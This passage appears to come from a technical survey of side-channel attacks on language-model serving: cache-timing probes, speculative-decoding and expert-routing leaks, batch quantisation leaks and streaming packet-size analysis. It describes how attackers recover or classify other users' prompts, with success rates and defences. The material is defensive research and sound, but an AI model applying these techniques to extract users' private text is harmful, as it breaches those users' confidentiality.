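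PromptPeek also needs the victim's text to stay in memory while the attacker guesses it. The average length of text recovered hardly changed with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users it fell sharply, because their requests used up the memory and the engine discarded the victim's text. Cutting the GPU's usable memory below 70 GB had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a local server, and they note that in a public cloud the attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

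Better guesses reduce the time the attack needs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTILEAK*, kept the same response-order signal and improved the model that suggests guesses. Their attacker knows the general subject of the victim's prompts, such as medicine or finance, but has no template for them. They first trained a small model on public questions and answers from that field, then looked for tokens it still ranked low. In "Patient presents skin rash", for example, the model ranked "skin" only 478th. A second round of training taught the model to rank each of these tokens above the wrong one it had ranked higher. Ordinary training is dominated by common language, so it is least effective on these words, which are often the private part of a prompt.

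The largest improvement among several models and datasets was on financial questions, where a 3-billion-parameter model needed 12.48 times fewer requests per token than the same model without the extra training. That result doesn't mean attacks in general improved as much. Simply extending the first round of training raised the number of guesses to as much as 3.70 times the baseline. Still, an attack that needs fewer requests can finish before the victim's text leaves the cache, so short retention protects less than the PromptPeek figures suggest.

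Wu and colleagues suggest moving a request forward only if it matches at least two, three or four more tokens than the others, so an attacker would have to guess that many at once. Another remedy is to return to serving requests in arrival order, which removes the reordering but leaks cache hits in another way. Arrival order was the default in the SGLang version that Sun and Xiao tested in 2026. Wu and colleagues had left it out of their study because they considered it unsuited to cache sharing.

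### A hit's saving passes to every request behind it

When a request hits the cache, it needs less processing time. Under a work-conserving scheduler, every request queued behind it then starts earlier by the full time saved.

In this example, a scheduler can process up to four units of work per step. A probe, P, has four units of guessed text followed by one unit of new text. Seven one-unit requests, A to G, wait behind it and are unrelated to the guess.

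| Step | Guessed text not in the cache | Guessed text in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P P P P | P A B C |
| 2 | P A B C | D E F G |
| 3 | D E F G | later requests |

The hit saves one step of work, and all seven requests finish one step earlier. The same effect explains the measurement on an idle L40S in the previous section, where each of 16 requests behind a 1,024-token hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The GPU skipped about 68 milliseconds of work once, but the total waiting time across the 16 requests fell by more than a second.

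Even a small hit can make the requests behind it finish a step earlier if they are the right size. In the next example, the guess is one unit long and is again followed by one unit of new text. Request A needs three units, and B and C need four each.

| Step | Guessed text not in the cache | Guessed text in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P P A A | P A A A |
| 2 | A B B B | B B B B |
| 3 | B C C C | C C C C |
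| 4 | C | later requests |

Without the hit, one unit of every request spills into the following step, so A, B and C all finish a step later. Sun and Xiao tested this with a 16-token hit and eight requests behind it. The first seven requests finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier than after a miss. The last finished only about 30 milliseconds earlier, because the step it spilled into was nearly empty. Timing the requests behind the probe gave an advantage of 0.987, compared with 0.07 from the probe's own TTFT.

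A cache hit also speeds up answers that are already in progress. With 16 answers under way, a hit of 256 to 4,096 tokens made their next six tokens arrive 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner. SGLang showed the same effect, with shifts of 9 to 389 milliseconds and an advantage of 0.957 to 0.983. The attacker's other requests contain only fresh text, so disguising the probe's own response time doesn't stop their timing from revealing the hit.

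### Reading the shift on a busy server

Other customers' requests also occupy the steps, so a late response on a busy server may not be caused by a cache miss. Sun and Xiao's attacker therefore looks for the boundaries between steps. Requests that finish prefill in the same step receive their first tokens together, so the responses to a burst of short requests arrive in clusters. The attacker places some of these requests ahead of the probe and some behind it, and can then see how much of their own work fits into a step and whether the probe took up the extra space that a miss would need.

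Sun and Xiao replayed recorded Azure traffic on one vLLM instance. With no load, and at a quarter and half of capacity, a single probe detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of 0.980 to 1.000. For the 1,024-token texts at the two busier levels, the probe's own TTFT had given an advantage of at most 0.19. An early run had detected 256-token texts much less reliably because of a flaw in the attack's design. They corrected the flaw and froze the design before collecting the data for these results, then repeated the run with the same settings.

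False positives were rare enough to make the attack useful even when few of the candidate texts are in the cache. When only clear readings counted as hits, the attacker reported a hit in 732 of 733 trials with the text in the cache and in 1 of 782 without it. Allowing for sampling error, a reported hit would be correct at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 were in the cache, but this lower bound falls to 14% for one in 1,000.

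The main condition is that nobody else's request enters the queue during the burst. If other requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and the burst occupies w seconds, the chance of this is

e^(−λw).

At half capacity, with 2.27 other requests per second, a burst lasting about a tenth of a second has an 80% chance of being undisturbed. Above about ten requests per second on an L40S, no burst could be short enough to reach 80%. The attack is less fragile than these figures suggest, because most intruding requests don't change the answer. For 1,024-token texts, an intruding request was likely to cause an error only if its length fell within a certain range. Errors occurred in 24 of 44 cases within that range, compared with 3 of 180 outside it.

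Results were similar with another traffic record, of mostly short API calls, and with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. When the attacker's responses passed through an encrypted proxy on another machine, the advantage was 0.882 to 0.975 at up to half load. But the false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%, which matters a lot to anyone searching for a rare text.

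Sun and Xiao also tried the attack on a complete application that answered questions using passages retrieved from 48 Wikipedia articles. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four candidate passages was retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for guessing. Identifying the passage can reveal the subject of the victim's question.

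### Where the attack weakens

At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the engine had already discarded the victim's text from the cache. When memory was nearly full, the text was missing in 26% to 32% of the trials where it should have been cached, compared with 2% to 11% when memory was about half full. A provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time would remove this obstacle for the attacker. At 90% of capacity and above, the attacker's requests and everyone else's together overloaded the server.

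Spreading the service over several instances also makes detection harder. The ranges below cover a quarter and half load on L40S GPUs.

| Deployment | 1,024-token text | 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Two instances, cache-aware routing | 0.87–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four instances, cache-aware routing | 0.60–0.71 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Four instances, cache-blind routing, a probe for each | 0.34–0.41 | 0.62–0.74 |

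Cache-aware routing helps the attacker by sending the probe to the instance that holds the victim's text. With routing that ignores the cache, a single probe for a 1,024-token text achieved only 0.45 on two instances and 0.02 to 0.11 on four. Such routing also makes the cache less useful to honest users. If a router spreads requests evenly over N instances, a repeated prompt reaches the one instance that holds its cached copy only once in N times, so the average saving also falls to 1/N.

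Short texts are difficult to detect on a busy server with a large token budget, because the attacker has to fill each step with requests shorter than the text they are testing for. With the L40S's budget of 2,048 tokens, the method could in theory detect texts as short as about 34 tokens. On a larger GPU with a budget of 8,192 tokens, the attacker's advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. The attacker could read single 16-token blocks only on an idle engine.

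With larger models, the attacker's own requests can push the victim's text out of the cache. On a 70-billion-parameter model at half load, the attacker's burst of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens often did this before the probe reached the text, and the attacker's advantage fell to about 0.45. Sun and Xiao used the attack only to test membership, not to reconstruct a prompt.

### Testing commercial services for load visibility

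None of these experiments used a commercial service, where an attacker doesn't know how many instances there are or which one handles a request. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao therefore tested whether customers of three commercial APIs could detect one another's requests at all. They call this load visibility and define it, for a given set of requests, as the greatest advantage an observer of their timing could have in telling whether another request was present.

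Load visibility limits what those requests can reveal about a cache hit:

advantage in telling a hit from a miss ≤ load visibility of the hit + load visibility of the miss.

The hit and the miss can each be compared with a third case, in which the request is absent. If neither differs much from this third case, they can't differ much from each other. A provider can therefore test for the problem without creating a cache hit, even before it allows customers to share a cache.

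In each trial, one request carried either a 64-token prompt or a very long prompt of fresh text. Other 64-token requests went out just before and after it, and Sun and Xiao tried to tell from the timing of those requests which prompt had been sent. They used the first request's own TTFT as a control, since the test means little if the long prompt doesn't slow even its own response.

| Service and model | Advantage from the request's own TTFT | Advantage from a neighbour's TTFT | 95% upper bound for the neighbour |
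|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

Measurement noise alone could produce all three upper bounds. In the Anthropic test, the long prompt of 131,072 tokens delayed its own response by about 1.4 seconds. The typical response time of the 16 requests sent after it changed by 2 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from −2 to 5.5 milliseconds. In the laboratory, a difference of 1,024 tokens had shifted every later request by 68 milliseconds.

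By the inequality above, the largest bound, 0.037, limits a neighbour's advantage in detecting a hit to 0.074. This assumes that a long prompt is at least as noticeable as the hit or miss it stands for, provided it takes the same route and requires at least as much computation.

### Why the laboratory and commercial results differ

The laboratory attack depends on the attacker's requests reaching the same instance as the probe, entering a fairly quiet queue and returning with timing precise enough to tell one step from the next. A large service can break all three conditions without being designed to. If the router sends a long prompt to one instance and the next request to another, the second request does not wait for the first. On Anthropic's API, response times within a burst typically varied by 100 to 190 milliseconds, and the responses came back in almost random order. Variation of this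 size could hide a shift of one step even if some of the requests shared an instance.

An attacker might try to get the requests sent to the same instance by giving them a common prefix, since many routers favour an instance that already holds it. Sun and Xiao tested this with their own prefixes and again found nothing beyond noise. But with about 200 trials per service, the upper bounds were looser, reaching 0.138 for OpenAI. OpenAI documents that it sends such requests to a machine holding the prefix, while Anthropic and Google don't say whether they do.

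The bounds in the table are for an attacker who reads one neighbour, whereas the laboratory attack combines many. When Sun and Xiao combined all 16 later requests and compared them with the earlier ones, the estimates stayed close to zero, but the upper bounds rose to as much as 0.168 for OpenAI and 0.148 for Gemini. Doubling these to cover hits and misses gives about 0.34 and 0.30. For Anthropic, a larger sample kept the combined bounds at about 0.05. The results are good evidence against an effect as strong as the laboratory's 0.98, but they don't rule out a weaker one on at least some of the services.

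A repeat of the OpenAI test was larger but less informative. It used prompts of only 16,384 tokens, and even the request's own TTFT gave an advantage of just 0.115. Since the long prompt was barely detectable from its own response, failing to detect it from a neighbour's is only weak evidence that one request does not affect the other's timing.

The test also covers only the models, routes and timing statistics that Sun and Xiao tried. An attacker who could recognise unusually quiet moments or control routing might do better. A company that runs its own model on one or two instances is much closer to the laboratory setting and can't rely on the commercial results. Those results also don't rule out an attacker detecting a cache hit directly. In the control, a request's own timing remained easy to read on all three services, so sharing a cache between customers would still expose long matches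 unless the provider hid them.

### Reading memory use from the gaps between tokens

Other customers' work can also show up after the first token. In each decode step, the GPU reads the stored keys and values of every running request, so more text in memory makes the step longer for everyone in the batch. Wang and colleagues, who studied the long-answer floods, model the duration of a step as

step time ≈ (bytes of KV cache in use / memory bandwidth) + fixed time.

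The figures given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B on an L40S imply that every additional 10,000 tokens held by running requests would add about 1.5 milliseconds to each gap between output tokens. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the floods lengthened these gaps by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. Measurements inside the GPU showed that reading the KV cache became slower, while operations limited by arithmetic did not.

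They trained a small classifier to estimate how full the cache was from the token gaps in the attacker's own responses, and its estimates closely tracked the true level as it rose and fell. These estimates reveal how busy the server is but not what anyone wrote. The attacker in their study used them to choose when to overload the server. The test of whether load is visible on commercial services measured only first-token timing, so it doesn't establish whether customers of those services can estimate memory use this way.

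## Speculative decoding and expert routing: work that depends on content

The time between tokens can also depend on the text of the answer, even on a server with no other customers and no shared cache. Speculative decoding needs fewer passes of the large model when the text is predictable. In a mixture-of-experts model, the tokens in a step determine which weights the GPU has to read, and therefore how long the step takes.

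### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding uses a GPU's spare arithmetic capacity during decode to check several tokens at once. A fast draft model proposes the next k tokens, one after another. The large model then processes all k in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. It keeps the proposed tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts all k, it adds one more. Each pass therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens.

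Suppose the large model accepts each proposed token with probability a, independently of the others. The pass always produces one token. It produces a second if the first proposal is right, which has probability a, a third if the first two are right, which has probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With four proposed tokens, this gives 4.1 tokens per pass for easy text (a = 0.9) but only 1.9 for hard text (a = 0.5). A 100-token answer then takes about 24 passes if it is easy and 52 if it is hard. In a real answer, the acceptance rate also changes from phrase to phrase, so the pattern of token timings can identify the answer better than its average speed can.

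Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) cite speed-ups of two to five times from speculative decoding in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google uses the technique for the AI Overviews in its search engine and for its Gemma 4 models, and that vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM support it.

### Identifying a conversation from its rhythm

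Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, first checked whether OpenAI's models answered easy prompts, such as counting to 100, faster than hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The GPT-4 release of June 2023 answered both at the same speed. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo that followed were 10% faster on easy prompts than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on easy prompts as on hard ones. Carlini and Nasr couldn't see which technique OpenAI used, so their results show that speed depended on content but not that speculative decoding was the cause.

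They then tested what a network observer could learn. On their own servers, running five open-source fast-decoding methods, the observer could tell medical conversations from coding ones with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after about ten messages. On the ChatGPT website, the observer needed only one answer to reach 79% accuracy with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, an advantage of roughly 0.6 if both topics were equally common. The observer also correctly identified which of ten languages was being used about half the time. The website attack used packet sizes as well as timing.

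These figures describe the services of 2024, and a timing profile can go out of date quickly. In a month-long test, the attack on GPT-3.5 worked well at first, but its accuracy then suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

Carlini and Nasr also tested a much stronger attacker, who can add a question to the victim's prompt and have it sent repeatedly, but can't read the answers. The prompt contained a secret number, and the question asked whether its first digit was, for example, 7. With the right wording, the draft model always proposed "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. If the answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the second token came late. Automatically rewording the question raised the success rate from 56.2% to 97.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model. Few attackers have this much control, though a company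 whose application fills in the prompt on the user's device might.

Wei and colleagues used packet sizes instead of timing. When a server sends all the tokens from one pass together, the packet's size reveals roughly how many proposals the large model accepted. They recorded the packet sizes of answers to 50 medical questions, asking each question up to 30 times, and trained a classifier on the recordings. The table shows how often the classifier matched a new answer to the correct question; guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

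| Method and source of proposed tokens | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST, text retrieved from a datastore | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD, a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE, word sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, a predictor that uses the large model's internal values | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The EAGLE test was the most realistic, with a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Arrival times alone identified only 14.4% of the questions, because network delays obscured the timing patterns. Sending each token in its own packet did not protect the victim, since the attack added up the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Wei and colleagues report the same 77.6% for a heavily loaded server, but they simulated the load as extra variation in timing and assumed that it did not affect packet sizes. Since the attack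 uses arrival times to group the packets, real congestion could make it less accurate.

The attack also required knowing the 50 questions in advance. When the victim worded them differently, the classifier's best accuracy fell to between 18.8% and 40%, depending on the method. In another test, Wei and colleagues trained it on questions about 50 common diseases, chosen without looking at the victim's questions. It named a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. An observer of open-ended conversations would therefore get a hint about the subject much more often than the exact question.

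### Leaking the text that supplies the guesses

REST takes its proposed tokens from a datastore of existing text, which may include other users' conversations. When several tokens arrive from one pass, the accepted proposals among them must have come from that datastore. An ordinary customer can therefore look for text from the datastore by requesting a lot of output and noting which parts arrive in groups.

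Wei and colleagues tried this on a datastore of 120,000 public chatbot conversations and extracted more than 25 tokens per second. They found 70,000 different sequences in three hours by asking the model for random paragraphs, and 200,000 by asking it to continue sequences they had already found. These counts include ordinary phrases that many people write, so they don't measure how much private information an attacker would get. The model also has to produce a sequence before the attacker can see that it was stored. The simplest defence is to put only public text in the datastore.

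### What it costs to hide speculation

A server can partly hide how many tokens each pass produces by sending tokens in groups. Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 passes into each packet, which reduced the attack's accuracy from 65% to 9.2% for LADE and from 49.2% to 11.2% for BiLD, but only from 100% to 52% for REST. This adds no GPU work, but if a pass takes 25 milliseconds, the user sees new text only every half-second. Some signal remains because the number of tokens still varies from group to group. Fixing that number would hide the variation, but text that is hard to predict would take longer to fill a group, so the server would also have to send groups on a fixed schedule.

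Carlini and Nasr propose such a schedule for single tokens. The server sends one token at each interval, or an empty message if none is ready. Using response times from GPT-4o, they calculated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase network traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. It would also cap output at 12.5 tokens per second, which would slow down any model that can write faster. Wei and colleagues instead padded every packet to the same size. This made their attack no better than guessing, but the text in each packet took up 230 times as much space.

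Turning speculation off removes the signal completely, because every pass then produces exactly one token. But the user loses the whole speed-up. In the earlier example, the easy and hard answers would both take 100 passes, instead of 24 and 52, although each pass would be slightly shorter without drafting. The loss is smaller on a busy server, where checking wrong proposals takes computing capacity away from other requests.

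Two follow-up papers describe attacks on the speed-up itself. *Mistletoe* (2026) changes prompts so that the large model rejects most proposals while the answer stays largely the same, and *Speedbumps* (2026) also looks for inputs that make speculation inefficient. Both threaten the availability of a service, not the confidentiality of its users' text.

### Why expert routing makes a step depend on the text

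A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block of weights in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, uses 6 of 64 experts per token in each such layer (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *MoEcho*).

The GPU has to read the weights of every expert that at least one token in the step uses. If ten tokens all go to the same six experts in a layer, it reads six sets of weights for that layer. If no two tokens share an expert, it reads 60. Two steps with the same number of tokens can therefore take different amounts of time because the content of the tokens differs.

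Sun and Xiao found that expert routing could defeat a defence that worked on a dense model. Their defence hides a cache hit by delaying the response until it would have been ready without the cache. One version matches that timing by replacing the skipped part of the prompt with other requests' tokens or dummy tokens, so that each step processes as many tokens as it would after a miss. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the dummy tokens went to different experts from the text they replaced. The table shows the attacker's advantage from a single probe at light load.

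| Cached text | No defence | Matching the number of tokens | Matching the experts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.010 |
| One repeated token | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.009 |
| Code | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.034 |

The fix was to use the cached text's own tokens as the dummies, so that they activate the same experts. Another version of the defence, which predicts how long a miss would take, needed separate timing estimates for different kinds of content. With these, the attacker's advantage was at most 0.023. A timing defence tested only on dense models may therefore fail on a mixture-of-experts model.

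### Observers on the same hardware

An attacker who runs a program on the victim's machine can see much more of the routing than a customer who only measures response times. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker has malware on the same computer or a virtual machine on the same physical server. During prefill, the attacker estimates how many tokens each expert processes. During decode, the model handles one token at a time, so the attacker can try to see which experts process each token of the answer.

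They first recorded these patterns directly to check that the patterns carry information. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts over 26 layers, prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia produced significantly different loads on 353 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, did so on 85. In the complete attacks, they measured the patterns through the hardware, inferred patients' private inputs with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses.

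The attacker needs unusual access for this. On a CPU, the attacker's program must run on the same core as the victim's and share its model library. On a GPU, it needs access to the performance counters, which measure how the chip is being used. A customer who reaches a model only through an API has neither kind of access. *GATEBLEED* (2025) also needs similarly close access. It identified which of two experts was active from a processor's power-saving behaviour, with 100% accuracy, but the experts had different numbers of layers, and the leak weakened as they became more alike.

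*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) finds that an attacker who has the list of chosen experts can learn almost as much as from the text itself. It does not cover how to obtain that list from a side channel. Even so, a provider should protect any logs of expert choices as carefully as the prompts.

Fully hiding the number of tokens each expert receives takes substantial extra resources. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for running a genomics model on encrypted data, an observer could use these counts to identify which of 16 groups of organisms a DNA sequence came from 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding the counts until they revealed nothing required 2.71 times the resources. A partial scheme reduced the accuracy to 25.0% and sent slightly less data than the unpadded system.

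### How a shared batch can change an answer

The router described so far chooses experts for each token separately, so other users' tokens affect how long the step takes but not which experts a token gets. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch, up to a fixed number. With 960 tokens, eight experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert takes 120. This balances the work perfectly, but another user's token can displace yours from an expert, which changes your answer.

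Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to read a victim's text. The attacker fills an expert's quota until one place is left, then guesses the victim's next token. If the guess is right, both tokens have the same score, and the one that comes first in the batch gets the place. The attacker swaps the order and checks whether their own output changes. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages this way.

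Each message was a single common English word, which the attacker guessed letter by letter. The model consisted of the first two layers of Mixtral-8x7B, modified to use expert-choice routing and rounding that produced ties. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could repeatedly have the victim's message processed with their own text. For each guess, the attacker also had to try every possible route through the experts. Two layers of eight experts have 2^16, or 65,536, routes, and each additional expert doubles that number. Yona and colleagues say the attack is not feasible against real systems. A provider can rule it out by not letting experts choose between different users' tokens.

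Dynamic quantisation can also mix users' data, though less obviously. Quantisation saves time and memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, which means rounding them to a limited set of values. In the dynamic form, the server sets the spacing of those values from the data it is processing. If it calculates one spacing for the whole batch, that spacing depends on the batch's largest and smallest numbers, so one user's request can change how another's numbers are rounded. Suppose the numbers in a batch range from −1 to 1. Dividing this range into 255 steps rounds 0.3 to 0.298. If another user's text adds a 4, the 255 steps have to cover −1 to 4, and 0.3 is rounded to 0.294.

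*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that these small changes can identify the other user's tokens. The attacker's request runs in the same batch as the victim's, and the attacker records the probability the model reports for its most likely next token. The attacker then reruns the same request on a private copy of the model, batching it with different candidate tokens until one reproduces that probability. Because this search happens offline, the victim needs to be in the attacker's batch only once. The attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of tokens, and on general-purpose models each token took about 1,000 to 1,300 tries.

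Those figures exclude runs that did not finish within four hours, which made up 4% and 12% of runs for the two general-purpose models. The largest model had only 135 million parameters, and the batch contained only the attacker's and the victim's requests. The attacker also needed the reported probability to match to about one part in a million. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, at a setting that should give identical results, the probabilities varied noticeably. They did not attempt the attack on a real service, where such noise would probably hide the signal unless the attacker found a way around it.

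The fix is still worth making because it has little or no downside. Calculating a separate spacing for each token removes the leak, is more accurate, and can be faster on modern GPUs. Most LLM engines already do this for 8-bit integers. But Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM's simplest option for 8-bit floating-point numbers used one spacing for the whole batch by default, as did functions in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, two general machine-learning frameworks. SGLang offered a single spacing per batch as an option.

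### The price of batch-invariant answers

Even without shared quantisation, another request in the batch can change an answer through ordinary rounding. Serving engines change the order of additions to suit the batch size, and the order can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed between loads for 790 problems and the final answer changed for 33.

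*CoRun* (2026) defines an engine as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. Researchers want this mainly to make results reproducible. The rounding differences depend more on the batch's size and shape than on its words, so they are a much weaker leak than shared quantisation.

The engines' own batch-invariant modes use one slower method of calculation for all batches. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal delay per output token, though some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with growing queues. *BlockLock* (2026) also found that vLLM's mode more than doubled latency. Reserving the mode for a few requests doesn't help much, because every other request in the batch has to use the slower method too. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 requests required the mode, but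 the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

Newer methods have much less overhead. BlockLock keeps the shape of the batch fixed and added 5.4% to 6.9% to latency in tests with batches of four. Detent keeps the fast methods but stops the engine from switching between them as the batch changes, which added 4% to 17% to the delay per output token. The operator has to tune Detent for the expected traffic, which took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. When Xin and colleagues used settings tuned for short chats on a server receiving long documents, the delay per token was 4.17 times what it was with the right settings, and the median TTFT rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds.

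Batch invariance of this kind does not fix expert-choice routing or shared quantisation, because Detent's guarantee holds only if a request's output depends mathematically on its own input alone, and both designs break that condition. Xin and colleagues say that 8-bit floating-point serving needs fixed or per-token spacing before it can be batch-invariant. Batch-invariant answers also don't arrive at a constant speed, so an engine with this protection can still reveal text through token timing.

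## Streaming: what packet sizes and gaps tell a network observer

A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs ten seconds for a 500-token answer. Most chat services stream their answers so that users don't have to wait that long, but each answer then crosses the network as hundreds of small packets, which an observer can measure.

### What encryption leaves visible

Chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol that protects most websites. TLS hides what a message contains but not when it travels, and its modern ciphers barely disguise its length:

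size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) gives an example in which a user asks a model about Portugal. The first packet of the answer is 95 bytes and carries "Port", and the second is 93 bytes and carries "ug". An observer who subtracts the 91 bytes of fixed wrapping gets 4 and 2, the lengths of the two tokens. Some services instead resend the whole answer so far with every new token, so the observer subtracts each packet's size from the next.

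For the sentence "I need more details about your rash." the token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, because most tokens include the space before the word. "I need some details about your rash." produces the same sequence, and so do many sentences about other subjects. Even a simple sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 possible completions, so the lengths alone don't identify the text.

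The observer sends nothing to the service, so rate limits can't slow this attack, and separate caches don't help either. The observer can also record the traffic and analyse it months later, whereas a cache probe has to arrive before the engine discards the victim's text.

### Turning token lengths into text

In early 2024, many chat services sent one token per packet with no padding, so packet sizes revealed the length of each token. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used language models to reconstruct sentences from these lengths. They first split the sequence into roughly sentence-long pieces, using one-character tokens, which are nearly always punctuation marks, to find the boundaries. One model predicted the first piece from its token lengths, and a second predicted each later piece from its token lengths and the text predicted for the piece before.

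Both models were trained on about 550,000 answers from GPT-4, because chat assistants reuse phrases, especially at the start of an answer. A version trained on ordinary web text got the topic of the opening right 5% of the time, compared with 53% for the version trained on GPT-4's answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 test answers, assuming the observer knows the length of every token.

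| Quality of the reconstruction | Opening piece | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar topic (similarity score above 0.5) | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| Nearly the same meaning (score above 0.9) | 27.1% | 8.8% |
| Every character correct | 12.9% | 1.1% |

The 27% reconstruction rate from this work covers only the opening piece of each response, though people often quote it as the rate for whole responses. The threshold for counting a topic as similar is also generous. Weiss and colleagues chose it using a survey of 100 people, and under it a reconstruction saying that alcohol harms sleep counts as a success even though the original was about the liver.

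Real traffic was harder to read. The observer identified the topic of the opening 38% of the time on the ChatGPT website and 41% on Microsoft's Copilot, but only 17.7% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The rate was 28% for subjects that the training data did not cover. The observer also can't check a guess, as Cloudflare points out, whereas a cache attacker can test one against the server.

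Weiss and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in February 2024. Most fixed it within a month, but Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks.

### Whisper Leak: recognising a topic without the words

An observer can look for everyone asking about a forbidden subject without knowing their exact words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise a topic directly from the sequence of packet sizes and gaps. The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models from major providers. They published the results in November 2025, after some of the providers had introduced fixes, but took all their measurements before those fixes.

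The researchers' target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to every model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make every request different, so that caching would not distort the timing. They kept 20 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings they had not been trained on.

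McDonald and Bar Or compared three kinds of classifier: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time; and a small version of the language model BERT. They sorted packet sizes and gaps into 50 ranges each and gave BERT the ranges as if they were words.

The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test. Each score is for the best of the three classifiers.

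| Model | Tokens per message | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 99.4% | 65.4% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
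| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the best score was above 97%. Packet sizes were usually enough, but timing mattered more for some services that sent several tokens at once. For Claude 3 Haiku, sizes alone and timing alone each scored about 80%, and combining them raised the score to 91%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not noticeably safer, and the score for o1-mini was 98.9%.

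### Finding one conversation in 10,000

About half of the conversations in that test were about money laundering. On a real network hardly any would be, so false alarms matter much more, as they do in a search for a rare cached text. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic,

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate).

A classifier that catches half of the target conversations can raise only one false alarm per 20,000 unrelated conversations if half of its alarms are to be correct. McDonald and Bar Or project that a classifier could reach 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those.

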